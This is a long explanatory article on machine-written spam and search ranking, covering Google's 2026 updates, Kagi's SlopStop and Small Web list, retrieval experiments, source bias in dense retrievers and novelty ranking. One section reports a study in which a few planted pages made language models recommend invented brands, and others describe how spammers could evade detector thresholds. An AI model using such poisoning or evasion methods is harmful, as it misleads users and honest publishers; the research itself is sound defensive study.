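Almost all the evidence on the 2026 updates comes from people who sell advice on ranking. The most detailed account is GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), in which the consultant Glenn Gabe describes four unnamed sites that fell sharply after the 18 August update.

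| Site | What it published | Search terms affected |
|---|---|---|
| In a field where bad advice can do serious harm | Pages from templates for many countries, filled out with AI text | Over 200,000 lost |
| Amazon affiliate | Product lists taken from Amazon, with affiliate links to its shop and AI text underneath | Over 14,000 lost |
| Product information | 1.5 million indexed pages, about 85% of them from templates, plus contributions from real users | Not given |
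| In a "risky niche" | Over 250,000 pages, with links that sent visitors to a still riskier site | Nearly 25,000 lost or lower |

These cases match the written rule well. In the third, the demotion also reached the sections that real users had written, so the penalty still applies to the whole site, as it did under Panda. But Gabe found his examples by looking for sites that had dropped or hearing from their owners, and he had no comparison group of similar sites that kept their rank, so his cases cannot show how much the update missed. Every site had faults besides AI text, so AI text alone may not have been enough to cause the demotions.

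Other marketers' observations fit this pattern less well. Search Engine Journal's *Reports Indicate Google’s Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* describes a Japanese marketer's impression that sites automated from the start had fallen in the rankings, while some first written by hand and automated later had survived. He warned that his sample was small. If he is right, spammers will pay more for established sites, as they already do for old domains. Members of a private marketing group claimed that their AI-generated pages had risen after the update.

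Google followed its September spam update with another core update in November 2026. In *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (2026), the marketer Dan Taylor compares it to Panda because whole folders and subdomains of templated pages lost visibility. If other sites show the same pattern, moving weak pages to a subdomain, as HubPages did in 2011, no longer offers much protection.

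## Kagi: reader reports and a hand-picked list of small sites

Google relies mostly on automatic systems to find spam. Kagi, a much smaller search engine, also asks its users. It has no advertisements and charges $10 a month, according to 404 Media's topic page *Google Search*. Subscribers can block a domain or move it up or down, but only in their own results, so spammers gain nothing by abusing this feature. Since November 2025, users have also been able to influence what everyone sees by reporting results that look machine-made.

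Kagi already had another defence against spam. It ranks sites filled with advertisements and trackers lower, according to *SlopStop*, the help page for its reporting system. This works whether a person or a machine wrote the text, because a page that earns money per view has to carry advertising. But it also lowers honest sites that depend on advertising, and it misses spam sites that exist only to sell links.

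### How SlopStop works

Kagi released SlopStop on 13 November 2025. "Slop" is slang for shoddy machine-made text, images and video. Kagi's *Introducing SlopStop* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as deceptive or low-value AI content made to win rank or attention rather than to help the reader.

Kagi users can report a suspicious result by clicking the shield icon next to it. Kagi reviews each report individually, using its own signals, and several reports about one domain speed up the review. If the page is machine-written, Kagi checks the rest of the domain. If more than about 80% of the domain's pages are machine-written, Kagi marks the whole domain as slop and lowers it in web search. Otherwise it labels only the reported page and doesn't change its rank. Kagi judges subdomains separately, so a shop full of machine-written product descriptions does not lower the rank of the same company's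 blog.

Kagi is stricter with images and videos, as it lowers a single machine-made item even if the rest of the source is genuine.

| Type of result | What Kagi does with one machine-made item | What Kagi does if the source is mostly machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Labels it | Labels and lowers the domain |
| Image | Labels and lowers it | Labels the domain and lowers its images |
| Video | Labels and lowers it | Labels and lowers the channel |

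Downranked results can still appear, especially for very specific queries. Users can hide machine-made images and videos completely, but this setting is off by default.

Reviews usually take less than a week, and the person who sent the report can follow its status. Any user can challenge a label by reporting the result as "not AI slop". Kagi then reviews the result again and, if it agrees, removes the label and adjusts the rank. Kagi does not mention notifying the site's owner, who may never find out about the label.

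Google's rule on scaled content depends on why someone made the pages. Kagi's definition of slop also mentions purpose, but its test for domains only measures how much of the text is machine-written. The test could therefore penalize a site of carefully checked machine translations and would miss a content farm with human writers. Kagi's machine-learning lead said at the launch that content need not be slop if someone put real effort into it and is accountable for it, but for the time being Kagi was only labelling content as AI or not.

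### What detector errors do to a ranking

Kagi does not publish how often its checks are wrong. In the study by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram caught 72.5% of machine-written English texts and wrongly flagged 4.5% of human-written ones. The table uses these rates to estimate how much reader reports help. It compares 10,000 ordinary pages, 10% of them machine-written, with 10,000 pages that readers have reported, assuming that 80% of the reports are correct.

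| Pages checked | Machine-written pages caught | Human pages wrongly flagged | Wrong flags as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 725 | 405 | 36% |
| Reported pages | 5,800 | 90 | 1.5% |

An engine that lowered the ranking of every page the detector flagged would therefore do a lot of damage to honest sites. Checking only reported pages would do much less. The benefit is probably smaller than this suggests, because readers may suspect the same human writing that detectors wrongly flag, such as tidy prose full of stock phrases.

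People whose writing looks machine-made have reason to worry about such tools. In 2026 the newsletter platform Substack added the Pangram detector, so any user can scan a piece of writing. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt* reports the backlash and notes that Pangram sometimes mistakes human text for AI text and AI text for human text.

On Kagi, wrongly flagging one page of a mostly human site does not lower that page's rank. Misjudging a whole domain is more serious. Errors are probably not random, because an author's style that triggers the detector on one page may well trigger it on most of the others. If they were random, a detector with a 4.5% error rate would almost never misjudge a domain, since it would have to be wrong about at least 17 of 20 pages.

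Kagi could also miss domains that are entirely machine-written. At the same detection rate, such a domain would appear to be only 72.5% machine-written, which is below the threshold. Kagi could correct for this, since with these error rates a domain that is 80% machine-written would appear to be about 59% machine-written. In other languages, where the detector caught only 36%, an entirely machine-written domain would be much further below the threshold.

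It can also use evidence other than the text. The machine-learning lead described looking for sudden bursts of posting, page layouts that spammers favour, a lack of links from real people, and new sites that suddenly publish lots of product reviews with affiliate links. The lead also said Kagi would rather let some slop through than label real writing as slop.

Spammers can also evade the threshold by adding human-written pages. Someone with 5,000 machine-written pages can bring their share down to 80% by adding 1,250 pages of text from out-of-copyright novels. A person looking at the site would notice, but a program that only counted pages would miss it. If a respectable newspaper adds a folder of machine-written shopping advice to its main site, Kagi labels only the pages it has checked, and those pages keep the newspaper's rank.

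### Hostile reports and overworked reviewers

Kagi lowers a reported site only if its reviewers agree that it is machine-written, so a hundred people who dislike a site cannot lower it just by reporting it. Their reports can get it reviewed sooner, though, and can waste the reviewers' time. A spammer can also waste the reviewers' time by challenging every label on his sites.

Reviewers only have to decide whether a program wrote a page, which limits abuse by leaving less room for political bias. In *Stopslop additions*, a post on Kagi's feedback forum, a user suggested letting people also report clickbait and poor factual accuracy, but warned that many would try to silence sources for saying things they didn't like.

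When SlopStop launched, Kagi did not pay anyone to review reports. Its machine-learning lead said that trusted long-time users would review them with help from detection software, and that Kagi would add reviewers as needed. Judging whole domains makes their work much easier. The 18 linked sites that He and Govindan found held more than 290,000 posts, but at ten minutes a site, one reviewer could check them all in three hours. If the owner had spread the posts over 2,900 domains, the reviews would take about 480 hours, and the domains would cost him about $29,000 a year instead of $180. Reports also depend on readers finding the site, so a domain that appears only for rare queries may never get one.

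Kagi has not published how many reports it has received or how many domains it has flagged, the figures the forum user wanted on a public dashboard. There also appears to be no independent evaluation of SlopStop as of late 2026. In online discussions that year, some subscribers complained that machine-written pages were becoming more common in their results, while others said they hardly saw any. These impressions are weak evidence about SlopStop itself, because Kagi gets some of its results through companies that supply other engines' listings, and those engines filter spam too.

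Kagi said at the launch that it would share its database of slop domains. This would let outsiders check its judgements, but mistakes would do more harm, because a wrong label could follow a site to every service that used the data. Spammers could also look up which of their domains to abandon.

### Whether being small protects Kagi

In a discussion on the forum Tildes, also titled *Introducing SlopStop*, one commenter argued that Kagi is too small to noticeably affect websites' traffic, and that only Google is big enough. If so, SlopStop does not make spam less profitable, but spammers also have little reason to attack it. At the $5 per thousand views assumed earlier, one visitor a day from Kagi is worth $1.83 a year. That is less than the price of the domain, and too little to justify writing 1,250 extra pages or recruiting fake reporters.

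Subscriptions also make fake reporters more expensive. A thousand paid accounts would cost $10,000 a month, although trial accounts might be cheaper. Free services lack this defence against Sybil attacks.

Kagi's small size makes attacks tailored to it unlikely, but it does not keep out ordinary spam, because sites built to rank on Google are on the same web that Kagi searches. The protection against tailored attacks is also weaker in some markets. People who pay for a search engine are probably better customers than average for software and gadgets, so a company selling an expensive product to programmers might find them worth targeting.

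### The Small Web list

Kagi also promotes sites that people have chosen. It launched Small Web in September 2023 with nearly 6,000 sites, mostly personal blogs. Ludditus' *Who isn’t on the Big Bad Web?* (2026), by a blogger whose own site is on the list, counted 35,705 sites in May 2026. The list has grown by an average of about 930 sites a month, still few enough for people to review one by one, but it covers only a tiny part of the web.

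Kagi collects posts from the past week and automatically shows them in its ordinary search results when they fit the query. A separate website opens a random recent post, and in March 2026 Kagi added categories, browser extensions and mobile apps. Kagi does not publish how far up a listed post moves in the search results.

The list is a public file on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. Anyone can propose an addition, provided the site meets Kagi's rules:

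- It must be a personal blog in English, with a post from the past 12 months and an RSS feed, which is a file that lists the newest posts for other programs to read.
- It must not contain machine-generated text, advertisements, undisclosed affiliate links or pop-ups asking readers to sign up for a newsletter.
- People who submit their own blog must add at least two blogs by others that are not yet on the list.

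Kagi has separate lists for web comics and YouTube channels. A listed channel may have at most 400,000 subscribers and post at most twice a week. The posting limit is a simple defence against mass production, since it removes the advantage of being able to make videos with little effort. Kagi sets no posting limit for blogs. Anyone can propose removing a site but has to name the rule it breaks.

The most common complaint is that these rules leave out much of what people love about the small web. Kagi's *Small Web Just Got Bigger* describes Small Web as personal blogs, independent videos, comics and other non-commercial spaces. One user estimated that 90% of his bookmarks fitted the spirit of the small web but that perhaps 10% could get onto the list. The rules exclude the late Sheldon Brown's much-loved site on bicycle repair because it is a reference work with advertising. They also exclude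 every blog on Substack, while allowing individual blogs on WordPress and Blogspot. Some users defended excluding Substack because its sign-up pop-ups annoy them. A blogger who writes one excellent article every two years may not get in either.

Kagi does not seem to have answered these complaints directly, though it has loosened its 2023 ban on people submitting their own sites. The remaining rules make some sense as spam defences, since most content farms earn money from advertising and requiring recent posts keeps out some abandoned domains. But a program can post every week more easily than a person can, so the recency rule works against careful writers and does nothing to stop machine-generated sites.

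The list has not kept out all machine-written text. In 2026 some users found posts that sounded strongly like AI, and one reported what looked like a machine-written advertisement for a cattle-fencing service. The project's maintainer told a critic that one person built and maintained it, and that anyone could propose removing a blog. A blog stays on the list unless someone proposes removing it.

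Because the list is public, a spammer can also look through it for blogs whose domains have lapsed, buy one of the domains and fill it with machine-written posts. Those posts may rank higher, but the spammer gains less than he would from taking over one of TrustRank's seeds, because Kagi does not describe passing trust from listed sites to the sites they link to.

The original list came partly from Hacker News discussions and collections of engineers' blogs, and proposing a site still requires some knowledge of GitHub. The list leans toward software, as did the Hacker News list that Lofgren tried on Marginalia. Of the 18 posts that Ludditus picked from a quick random browse, ten were about AI or other software.

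### Slop Evader: only pages from before ChatGPT

Slop Evader, a browser extension by the artist Tega Brain, uses a much simpler test, returning only pages from before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT (404 Media, *'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It’s 2022*). It needs no detector, reports or reviewers. ProPakistani's *This Browser Extension Can Help You Avoid “AI Slop” Online* (2025) quotes Brain's worry about the "sowing of mistrust in our relationship with media". The extension's Firefox page lists about 5,000 users.

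The date cutoff removes nearly all text by modern language models, but also everything that people have written since. A search on a recent election or a new medicine returns nothing useful. Bestvater and colleagues classed 35% of dated English pages from after ChatGPT's release as machine-written, so the extension discards almost two human-written pages for every machine-written one. It also keeps older spam, including any surviving articles that content farms commissioned before 2022.

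The extension gets its results from Google's search API, which lets other programs run Google searches, according to Brain's description, quoted in Frost's *Slop Evader*. The method is only as reliable as the dates, and a publisher can put a false date on a page. Google could instead use the day its crawler first found the page. A spammer cannot change that day, but could still buy an old site and replace the text at the same addresses.

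## What happens when machine-written pages fill the pool

Slop Evader deals with machine-written text by discarding every recent page. A search engine that keeps recent pages has to rank human and machine-written ones together, and outsiders can't see how the mixture affects its results. Researchers therefore add machine-written documents to a small, fixed set of documents, called a pool, and record which ones a ranking method puts first.

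Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, ran such an experiment at NAVER, a South Korean search company. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of search queries, and fetched the text of ten pages that Google returned for each. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model of the kind a content farm might use, then wrote 20 more pages per question, each combining a random selection of the ten originals. The prompt told the model to act as a search-optimisation specialist and work in distinctive keywords from the originals. The researchers added the new pages one at a time, so each question's pool grew from 10 pages to 30 and the machine-written share rose from zero to two thirds.

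Two rankers chose the ten best pages at each stage. One was BM25, which scores a page by the query words it contains, and the other was GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano then wrote an answer from the chosen pages, and the larger GPT-5-mini checked it against the known answer. On the original pages alone, the two rankers performed almost equally well.

### Pages rewritten from the originals

A ranker that picked ten pages at random would, on average, choose machine-written pages in proportion to their share of the pool. The second column of the table is therefore the share expected by chance.

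| Machine-written pages added per question | Share of the pool | Share of BM25's top ten | Share of the language model's top ten | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Machine-written pages filled 80% of the top ten in the last row, compared with the 67% expected from random choice. Their advantage is clearer from the share of each kind of page that reached the top ten. With 20 pages added, BM25 put 40% of the machine-written pages in the top ten and 19% of the originals, so a machine-written page was about twice as likely to get in. With ten added, the language model picked 76% of the machine-written pages and 24% of the originals. The row for five pages understates the effect, because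 five pages can fill at most half of the top ten, and more than four of them got in.

These pool shares are plausible given the estimates for English pages and new articles, but the share among pages that fit a given query may differ considerably.

The accuracy of the answers barely changed, and with 1,000 questions a difference of two points can easily arise by chance. Choosing the new pages also made sense, because 66.8% of them contained the right answer, compared with 51.7% of the originals. A page that merges several sources is more likely to include the fact the reader wants. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a bias towards machine-written text from a preference for pages that contain the answer.

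### Pages with false facts

For a second pool, the researchers had the model write catchy pages without using the originals, then replace names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. GPT-5-mini still found the right answer on 38.4% of these pages, so the replacements often left the fact needed for the answer unchanged.

| False pages added per question | Share of the pool | Share of BM25's top ten | Share of the language model's top ten | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model |
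|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 14% | 0.02% | 67.9% | 66.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 24% | 0.01% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| 20 | 67% | 19% | 0.09% | 65.6% | 67.9% |

At the end of the experiment, BM25 selected 9% of the false pages and 81% of the originals. This is better than chance, although Yu and colleagues call BM25's 19% to 24% a critical vulnerability.

The false pages probably ranked low in BM25 because they lacked the keywords that the model had copied into the first set, while the originals were pages that Google had already ranked highly for the same question. BM25 only counts words, so it can't have checked facts. A spammer could write false pages with the right keywords, and they would probably do much better, but the experiment did not test this. Yu and colleagues also don't explain why BM25's share fell from 24% to 19% while the number of false pages doubled. BM25's word weights depend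 on the whole pool, so adding pages can reorder the rest.

The language model kept out nearly all the false pages, including the 38.4% that contained the right answer. This suggests that it was reacting to the pages' thin or sensational style rather than testing their claims. Using it also takes a lot of compute, because it has to read the candidate pages for every query. When false pages did reach the top ten through BM25, they received at most 0.5% of the citations from the model that wrote the answers.

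Yu and colleagues suggest catching machine-written pages before they enter the index, using filters that flag very fluent text with few sources. Good human writers are fluent too, and many don't list their sources, so such filters would need careful testing on honest sites.

### What is lost when the answers stay right

In the first pool, about eight of the top ten results were recombinations of the same ten original pages. If one original gave a wrong date, several of the new pages could repeat it, and a reader comparing them would mistake the repetition for confirmation. The original authors would also lose most of their places in the top ten to pages built from their work. Ranking by novelty is one proposed remedy, since a recombined page adds little to its sources.

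Accuracy also can't be measured on questions that have no single right answer. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, studied 1,019 questions, mostly like "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?". Both work at the marketing agency Graphite, whose clients care about such answers. They collected the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for each question, and had a model answer it ten times from those pages. The ten answers usually differed. The researchers then had the model expand one answer into an article, added the article to the pool of pages, and had the model write ten new answers from passages that a search tool chose from the pool. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds.

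A list question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. Of 742 such questions, 7% had collapsed at the start and 74% at the end. For open questions that ask for advice, collapse meant that the answers paraphrased one another, and the share rose from 8% to 83%. Across all designs, including some that replaced the original sources directly, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. Answers did not collapse when the researchers added no new articles.

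When Druck and Smith replaced one source per round with a model-written article, 23% of the list questions had collapsed after the first round, close to the 29% that collapsed when they replaced every source at once. The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the sources would predict, even after the researchers allowed for quality.

Luck partly determined which answers survived. When asked about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, the model at first mentioned "xQc" in half of its answers and "Ninja" in many of them. After five rounds, every answer included xQc and none included Ninja. Nine separate runs of this question ended with different lists. A mention in an early answer could therefore matter more to a restaurant or a small software company than its merits.

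The simulation exaggerates the speed of this process because people published nothing new in the meantime and every machine-written article went straight into the pool. The prompt also told the model to expand its answer without changing it. But chatbots already cite a good deal of machine-written text. The detector GPTZero classed 38.9% of the sources that ChatGPT cited for these questions in January 2026 as wholly or partly machine-written, and 42.7% in June. Allaham and Diakopoulos found only about 16% for politics, health and the environment. Marketers compete much harder to appear in answers to questions about the best product, and GPTZero's figures include mixed texts.

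### Source bias

The pages in these experiments differed from the originals in content as well as style. To isolate the effect of style, Sunhao Dai and colleagues had a language model reword human passages without changing their meaning, then put both versions into one collection. In 2024 they reported that dense retrievers, the neural networks that rank texts by closeness to the query, tended to rank the machine-written version higher, which they called source bias.

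Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with four retrievers. One of them, ANCE, ranked the correct human-written passage first for 15.3% of queries about scientific claims, and the machine-written version of that passage first for 24.7%. The other three also favoured machine-written text.

The bias could matter for Google's FastSearch, which works partly like a dense retriever, but these studies did not test it.

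### The perplexity explanation

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, attributed source bias to perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The model gives each word a probability, p, based on the other words. For a text of n words, perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n).

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of one in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity because language models tend to choose probable words. Dense retrievers usually start out as language models trained to fill in missing words, and Wang and colleagues argued that some of this ability carries over into the retrievers' relevance scores. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that making a document more predictable also raises its score.

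In one test, a model reworded passages at different settings of temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words. Text produced at lower temperatures had lower perplexity and received higher scores from the retrieval model ANCE, with correlations stronger than −0.8 on three datasets. Human judges found little difference in quality between the versions.

Wang and colleagues then estimated the effect of perplexity on a text's score in two steps. They predicted perplexity from whether a human or a machine wrote the text, then used the predicted perplexity to explain the score. The effect had the expected sign in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and was statistically significant in ten. With only two kinds of author, the method amounts to dividing the gap in scores by the gap in perplexity. Any other difference between human and machine text that affects the score,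 such as length or vocabulary, therefore counts as an effect of perplexity.

They also proposed a correction:

corrected score = original score − β × perplexity.

Here β is the estimated effect, which is usually negative, so the correction raises the scores of less predictable texts. It needs only 128 training examples and no retraining. Ranking quality mostly fell by less than two points out of 100, although one retriever lost almost eight on a collection of medical papers. The correction sometimes went too far. On a collection of web searches, it moved ANCE's measured bias from −21, which favours machine-written text, to +35, which favours human-written text. A spammer who knew about the correction could also generate text at a higher temperature to get the score increase meant for human writers.

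Xion and Nejdl ran a stricter test and found little support for the idea that retrievers favor machine-written text because it is more predictable. For each pair of human and machine-written passages, they checked whether the passage that was more predictable to the retriever's own network also got the higher score. It did about half the time, as expected by chance. For Contriever, a retriever trained without relevance labels, it did in 42.2% of pairs on one dataset. Wang and colleagues found that average perplexity and average scores move together, but this can happen without perplexity determining which passage in a pair scores higher.

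### Learning the bias from relevance labels

Most of the retrievers in the early reports also shared a training set, MS MARCO, in which people have marked the passages that answer each query.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested whether this training causes the bias, using 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. They weighted each of the top five results by 1/log₂(1 + i), where i is its position, so the first result has a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the fifth 0.39. Their measure, ΔNDSR@5, is the human passages' share of the total weight minus the machine-written passages' share. It runs from −1, if machines wrote all five, to +1, if humans did. If humans wrote the first two results and machines the other three, it is 0.55 − 0.45, or about +0.1.

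The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, and 61 of these 70 results were statistically significant. The other eight retrievers had no common pattern. One general-purpose model favoured human-written text on 12 datasets, another favoured machine-written text on 13, and Contriever was evenly split between the two.

The researchers then trained Contriever on MS MARCO and measured it again.

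| Dataset | Before training on labels | After |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web searches) | +0.280 | +0.012 |
| Natural Questions (questions put to Google) | +0.186 | −0.038 |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | −0.135 | −0.282 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | −0.273 | −0.004 |

After training, Contriever favoured machine text on 12 of the 14 datasets, up from seven. On MS MARCO, a clear preference for human text almost disappeared, a shift of 0.268. Huang and colleagues describe the shift towards machine text as consistent, but on HotpotQA Contriever moved towards human text.

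One proposed explanation is that passages marked relevant in a retriever's training data also differ from the rest in style. They are on average more predictable and use slightly more specific words, and machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever can therefore learn to associate fluent text with relevance and later favor machine-written pages. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, accounts for only a small part of this. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, its correlation with the retriever's score was between −0.021 and −0.033, so it explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

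Xion and Nejdl found the same dependence on training data with a different measure, the gap between the scores of the human and machine versions as a percentage of their average. Positive values favor human text. Training on MS MARCO moved Contriever from +20 to −26 on scientific claims. When they trained it on human passages from Natural Questions, it scored +96 there. When they used machine-written rewordings of the same passages, it scored −50. The bias toward machine text may therefore grow with the supply of such text if engineers train future retrievers on web pages without checking who wrote them.

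Huang and colleagues tried two corrections, one of which changes the training examples. A retriever learns from passages it should rank high and passages it should rank low, and engineers usually pick the low ones from passages that no one has marked as relevant. The researchers instead used passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so that both groups had the same style. This reduced the average bias from −0.097 to −0.023 but also lowered ranking quality somewhat.

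The other correction leaves the trained retriever alone. A document's list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, and rewording by a machine shifts the points in roughly the same direction every time. The researchers estimated this direction, n, from 1,100 pairs of passages. They then removed the part of each document's list, v, that lies along it:

v′ = v − (v · n) n.

Averaged over five datasets, the correction left between 10% and 67% of the original bias, depending on the retriever. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests on text from a newer model. Applying it takes almost no extra resources. A spammer might still get round it by prompting for a different style, which the researchers did not test.

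### Rankers that match words

Dai and colleagues noticed that BM25, unlike dense retrievers, tended to favour human-written passages. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, testing BM25 and three other word-matching formulas on eight collections. When people wrote the queries, every formula ranked human-written passages higher on every collection. When GPT-4 reworded the queries, the preference weakened and sometimes reversed.

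One study concluded that word-matching formulas have no built-in preference for human or machine text, and reward documents whose mix of words resembles that of the queries. A language model tends to replace "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", so its text matches people's queries less and other models' queries more. The mismatch in wording between queries and documents predicted how strongly the formulas favored one source over the other, with correlations from 0.93 to 0.96. Human authors may therefore lose their ranking advantage as chatbots send more of the queries.

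This seems to conflict with the NAVER experiment, where BM25 favoured machine-written pages even though people wrote the queries. The prompt probably explains the difference. A faithful rewording replaces some of the original's keywords with synonyms, while NAVER instructed the model to include keywords. Source bias measured on neutral rewordings can therefore be a poor guide to how rankers treat spam, because spammers write pages to rank well.

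### Polluted pages in shopping answers

NAVER's answer model hardly ever cited false pages, but its questions had well-known answers, and shopping questions often don't. In March 2026 a consumer programme on Chinese state television exposed companies that planted fake reviews online so that chatbots would recommend invented brands.

Luo and Chen (2026) measured this risk in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*. They saved real search results for 225 products, replaced a real brand with an invented one in some of the saved pages, and asked 12 language models for recommendations. With three altered pages at the top of the results, the models recommended the invented brand in 13% to 74% of cases. With a single altered page in first place, the most vulnerable models recommended it about a quarter of the time. Most models recommended it less often for phones and home appliances, where they had more information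 about the leading brands, than for restaurants or food supplements. Some added praise for the invented brand that none of the pages contained.

The defences were weak. Telling the models to be suspicious of unfamiliar brands made the results worse on average. Two filters removed most of the invented brands, but also about two thirds of the genuine recommendations. Putting professional media first and pages that anyone can write last helped all six models it was tried on, and lowered the rate from 50% to 42%. This is a crude form of ranking by trusted sites, and it had little effect because the altered pages had already reached the top ten. The test used models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

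### What the pools leave out

Laboratory pools contain documents, but no links, site reputations or clicks. This matters most for the NAVER experiment, where the ten originals had already passed Google's tests of quality and the new pages competed with them without having to pass those tests. On the real web, a new page has to get into the index, and then it usually competes from a site that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the two least-linked of their six groups of sites account for about four fifths of the growth in machine-written pages since the end of 2021. A ranker that used links would place many of those pages lower, but not the ones on rented or expired domains with a good reputation.

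Click data could raise or lower the ranking of machine-written pages. Readers may leave a bland page quickly, but they may also be satisfied with one that merges ten sources and gives the answer, as NAVER's pages often did. The experiments also used only a few models, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their pages were optimised generically, not by an expert trying to beat a particular ranker.

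Evidence from live engines is mixed. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) reports a test much like He and Govindan's how-to searches on Bing. Of the sites in Bing's top 20 results, 9.84% were mostly machine-written, compared with 4.30% in a random sample of the web. That resembles the laboratory result, but spammers' preference for how-to topics may explain part of the gap. Graphite's figures for Google point the other way. Only an engine's owner can separate the effect of the text from that of links and clicks, by switching those signals off for a sample of real searches.

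## Ranking by what a page adds: from duplicate removal to Google's information gain patent

BM25 and dense retrievers score each page against the query and ignore the other results, so a list can fill up with rewrites of the same few pages, as in the NAVER experiment. A ranker that also compares the candidates with one another can demote pages that only repeat the others. Novelty here means how much a document adds to a specified set of other documents. That set can be the whole index, the results higher up the list, or the pages one user has already read, and the choice strongly affects which pages move up.

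### Finding copies

The simplest use of novelty is to remove duplicate pages, which are common even without spam. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) cites research that found more than 17% of the pages in a collection of US government web pages were essentially duplicates of others.

A program can compare two pages by cutting each into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, and dividing the number of shingles they share by the number of distinct shingles across both. The sentence "Descale a coffee maker every three months with white vinegar and water" has ten three-word shingles. If someone copying it changes "three" to "four", the two sentences share 7 of 13 distinct shingles, a score of 0.54. One changed word matters much less on a longer page. In a 1,000-word text, the same change leaves 995 of 1,001 shingles shared, a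 score of 0.99.

A million pages make about 500 billion pairs, so search engines compare short fingerprints instead of whole pages. MinHash uses a fixed scrambling rule to turn each shingle into a number, then keeps the smallest number on each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals the share of shingles they have in common. With 200 different rules, two pages that share 90% of their shingles will match on about 180 of the rules. SimHash stores one string of bits per page, and pages with nearly the same words get nearly the same string. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), MinHash generally performs better, but SimHash needs far less storage.

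When the engine finds a group of copies, it can show one and hide the rest. The fair choice is the earliest, but the engine only records when its crawler first found each copy. If the crawler visits a large copying site every hour and a small blog once a week, the copy can look older than the original. This may partly explain why Weintraub saw copied articles ranked above their sources.

Rewording defeats the method. "Every few months, run a mix of water and white vinegar through your coffee machine to remove limescale" gives the same advice as the first sentence but shares no three-word shingle with it, so the engine would treat both as originals. Spammers once had to reword text by hand or use software that swapped synonyms and often produced nonsense, but a language model does it fluently and cheaply. Wahle (2026), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and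 Detection*, reports that people trying to spot text reworded by GPT-3, a model from 2020, were right only 53% of the time. Most detectors, including commercial software, also did poorly.

Reworded text can sometimes be traced to its source. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search program that looks for a phrase but tolerates similar, missing and extra words. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 rewrote sentences from 10,000 web documents after being told to avoid direct plagiarism, and the test was to find the document each sentence came from. An exact search for word sequences ranked the right document first 65.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for SoftMatcha 2. A search engine's task is harder because it has billions of pages and cannot assume that a given page has a source. If a page merges several sources, as NAVER's did, there may be no single original to find.

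### Maximal marginal relevance

An engine could compare meanings instead of words, since a dense retriever can recognise that the two coffee sentences say nearly the same thing. It could not safely delete every page that resembles another, though, because honest writers on one subject also resemble one another. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed lowering such pages instead. Their method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), fills the list one place at a time. It considers only pages that an ordinary search has already found relevant enough, and gives the next place to the page with the highest value of

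λ × (similarity to the query) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to any page already on the list).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula gives the usual ranking by relevance, and at 0 it ranks pages only by how much they differ from those already chosen.

Suppose page A ranks first with a relevance of 0.90, and λ is 0.5, which weights relevance and novelty equally. Page B is a near-copy of A, and page C is less relevant but has different information. By relevance alone, B would come second. Under MMR, B scores 0.44 for relevance minus 0.475 for similarity to A, or −0.035. C scores 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 and moves ahead of B. Suppose there is also a page D, an invented story on the same subject.

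| Page | Relevance to the query | Similarity to A | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, a near-copy of A | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 |
| C, different information | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D, an invented story | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.325 |

D wins easily. It beats C at every setting of λ because it is both more relevant and less similar to A, and it beats B whenever λ is below about 0.83. The formula has no term for truth, and inventing something is the easiest way to be different. A reporter may need a week of phone calls to find a new fact, while a machine can make one up as easily as it writes any other sentence.

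This is the main objection to ranking by novelty, and the obvious remedy is to restore trust as a factor. Suppose the engine multiplies each page's relevance by a link-based trust score, which is 0.9 for C's site and 0.3 for D's. C then gets 0.17 and D 0.08, so the honest page ranks higher. But the ranking is now only as safe as the trust score, and a spammer who publishes the story on a well-linked expired domain may have a higher trust score than C.

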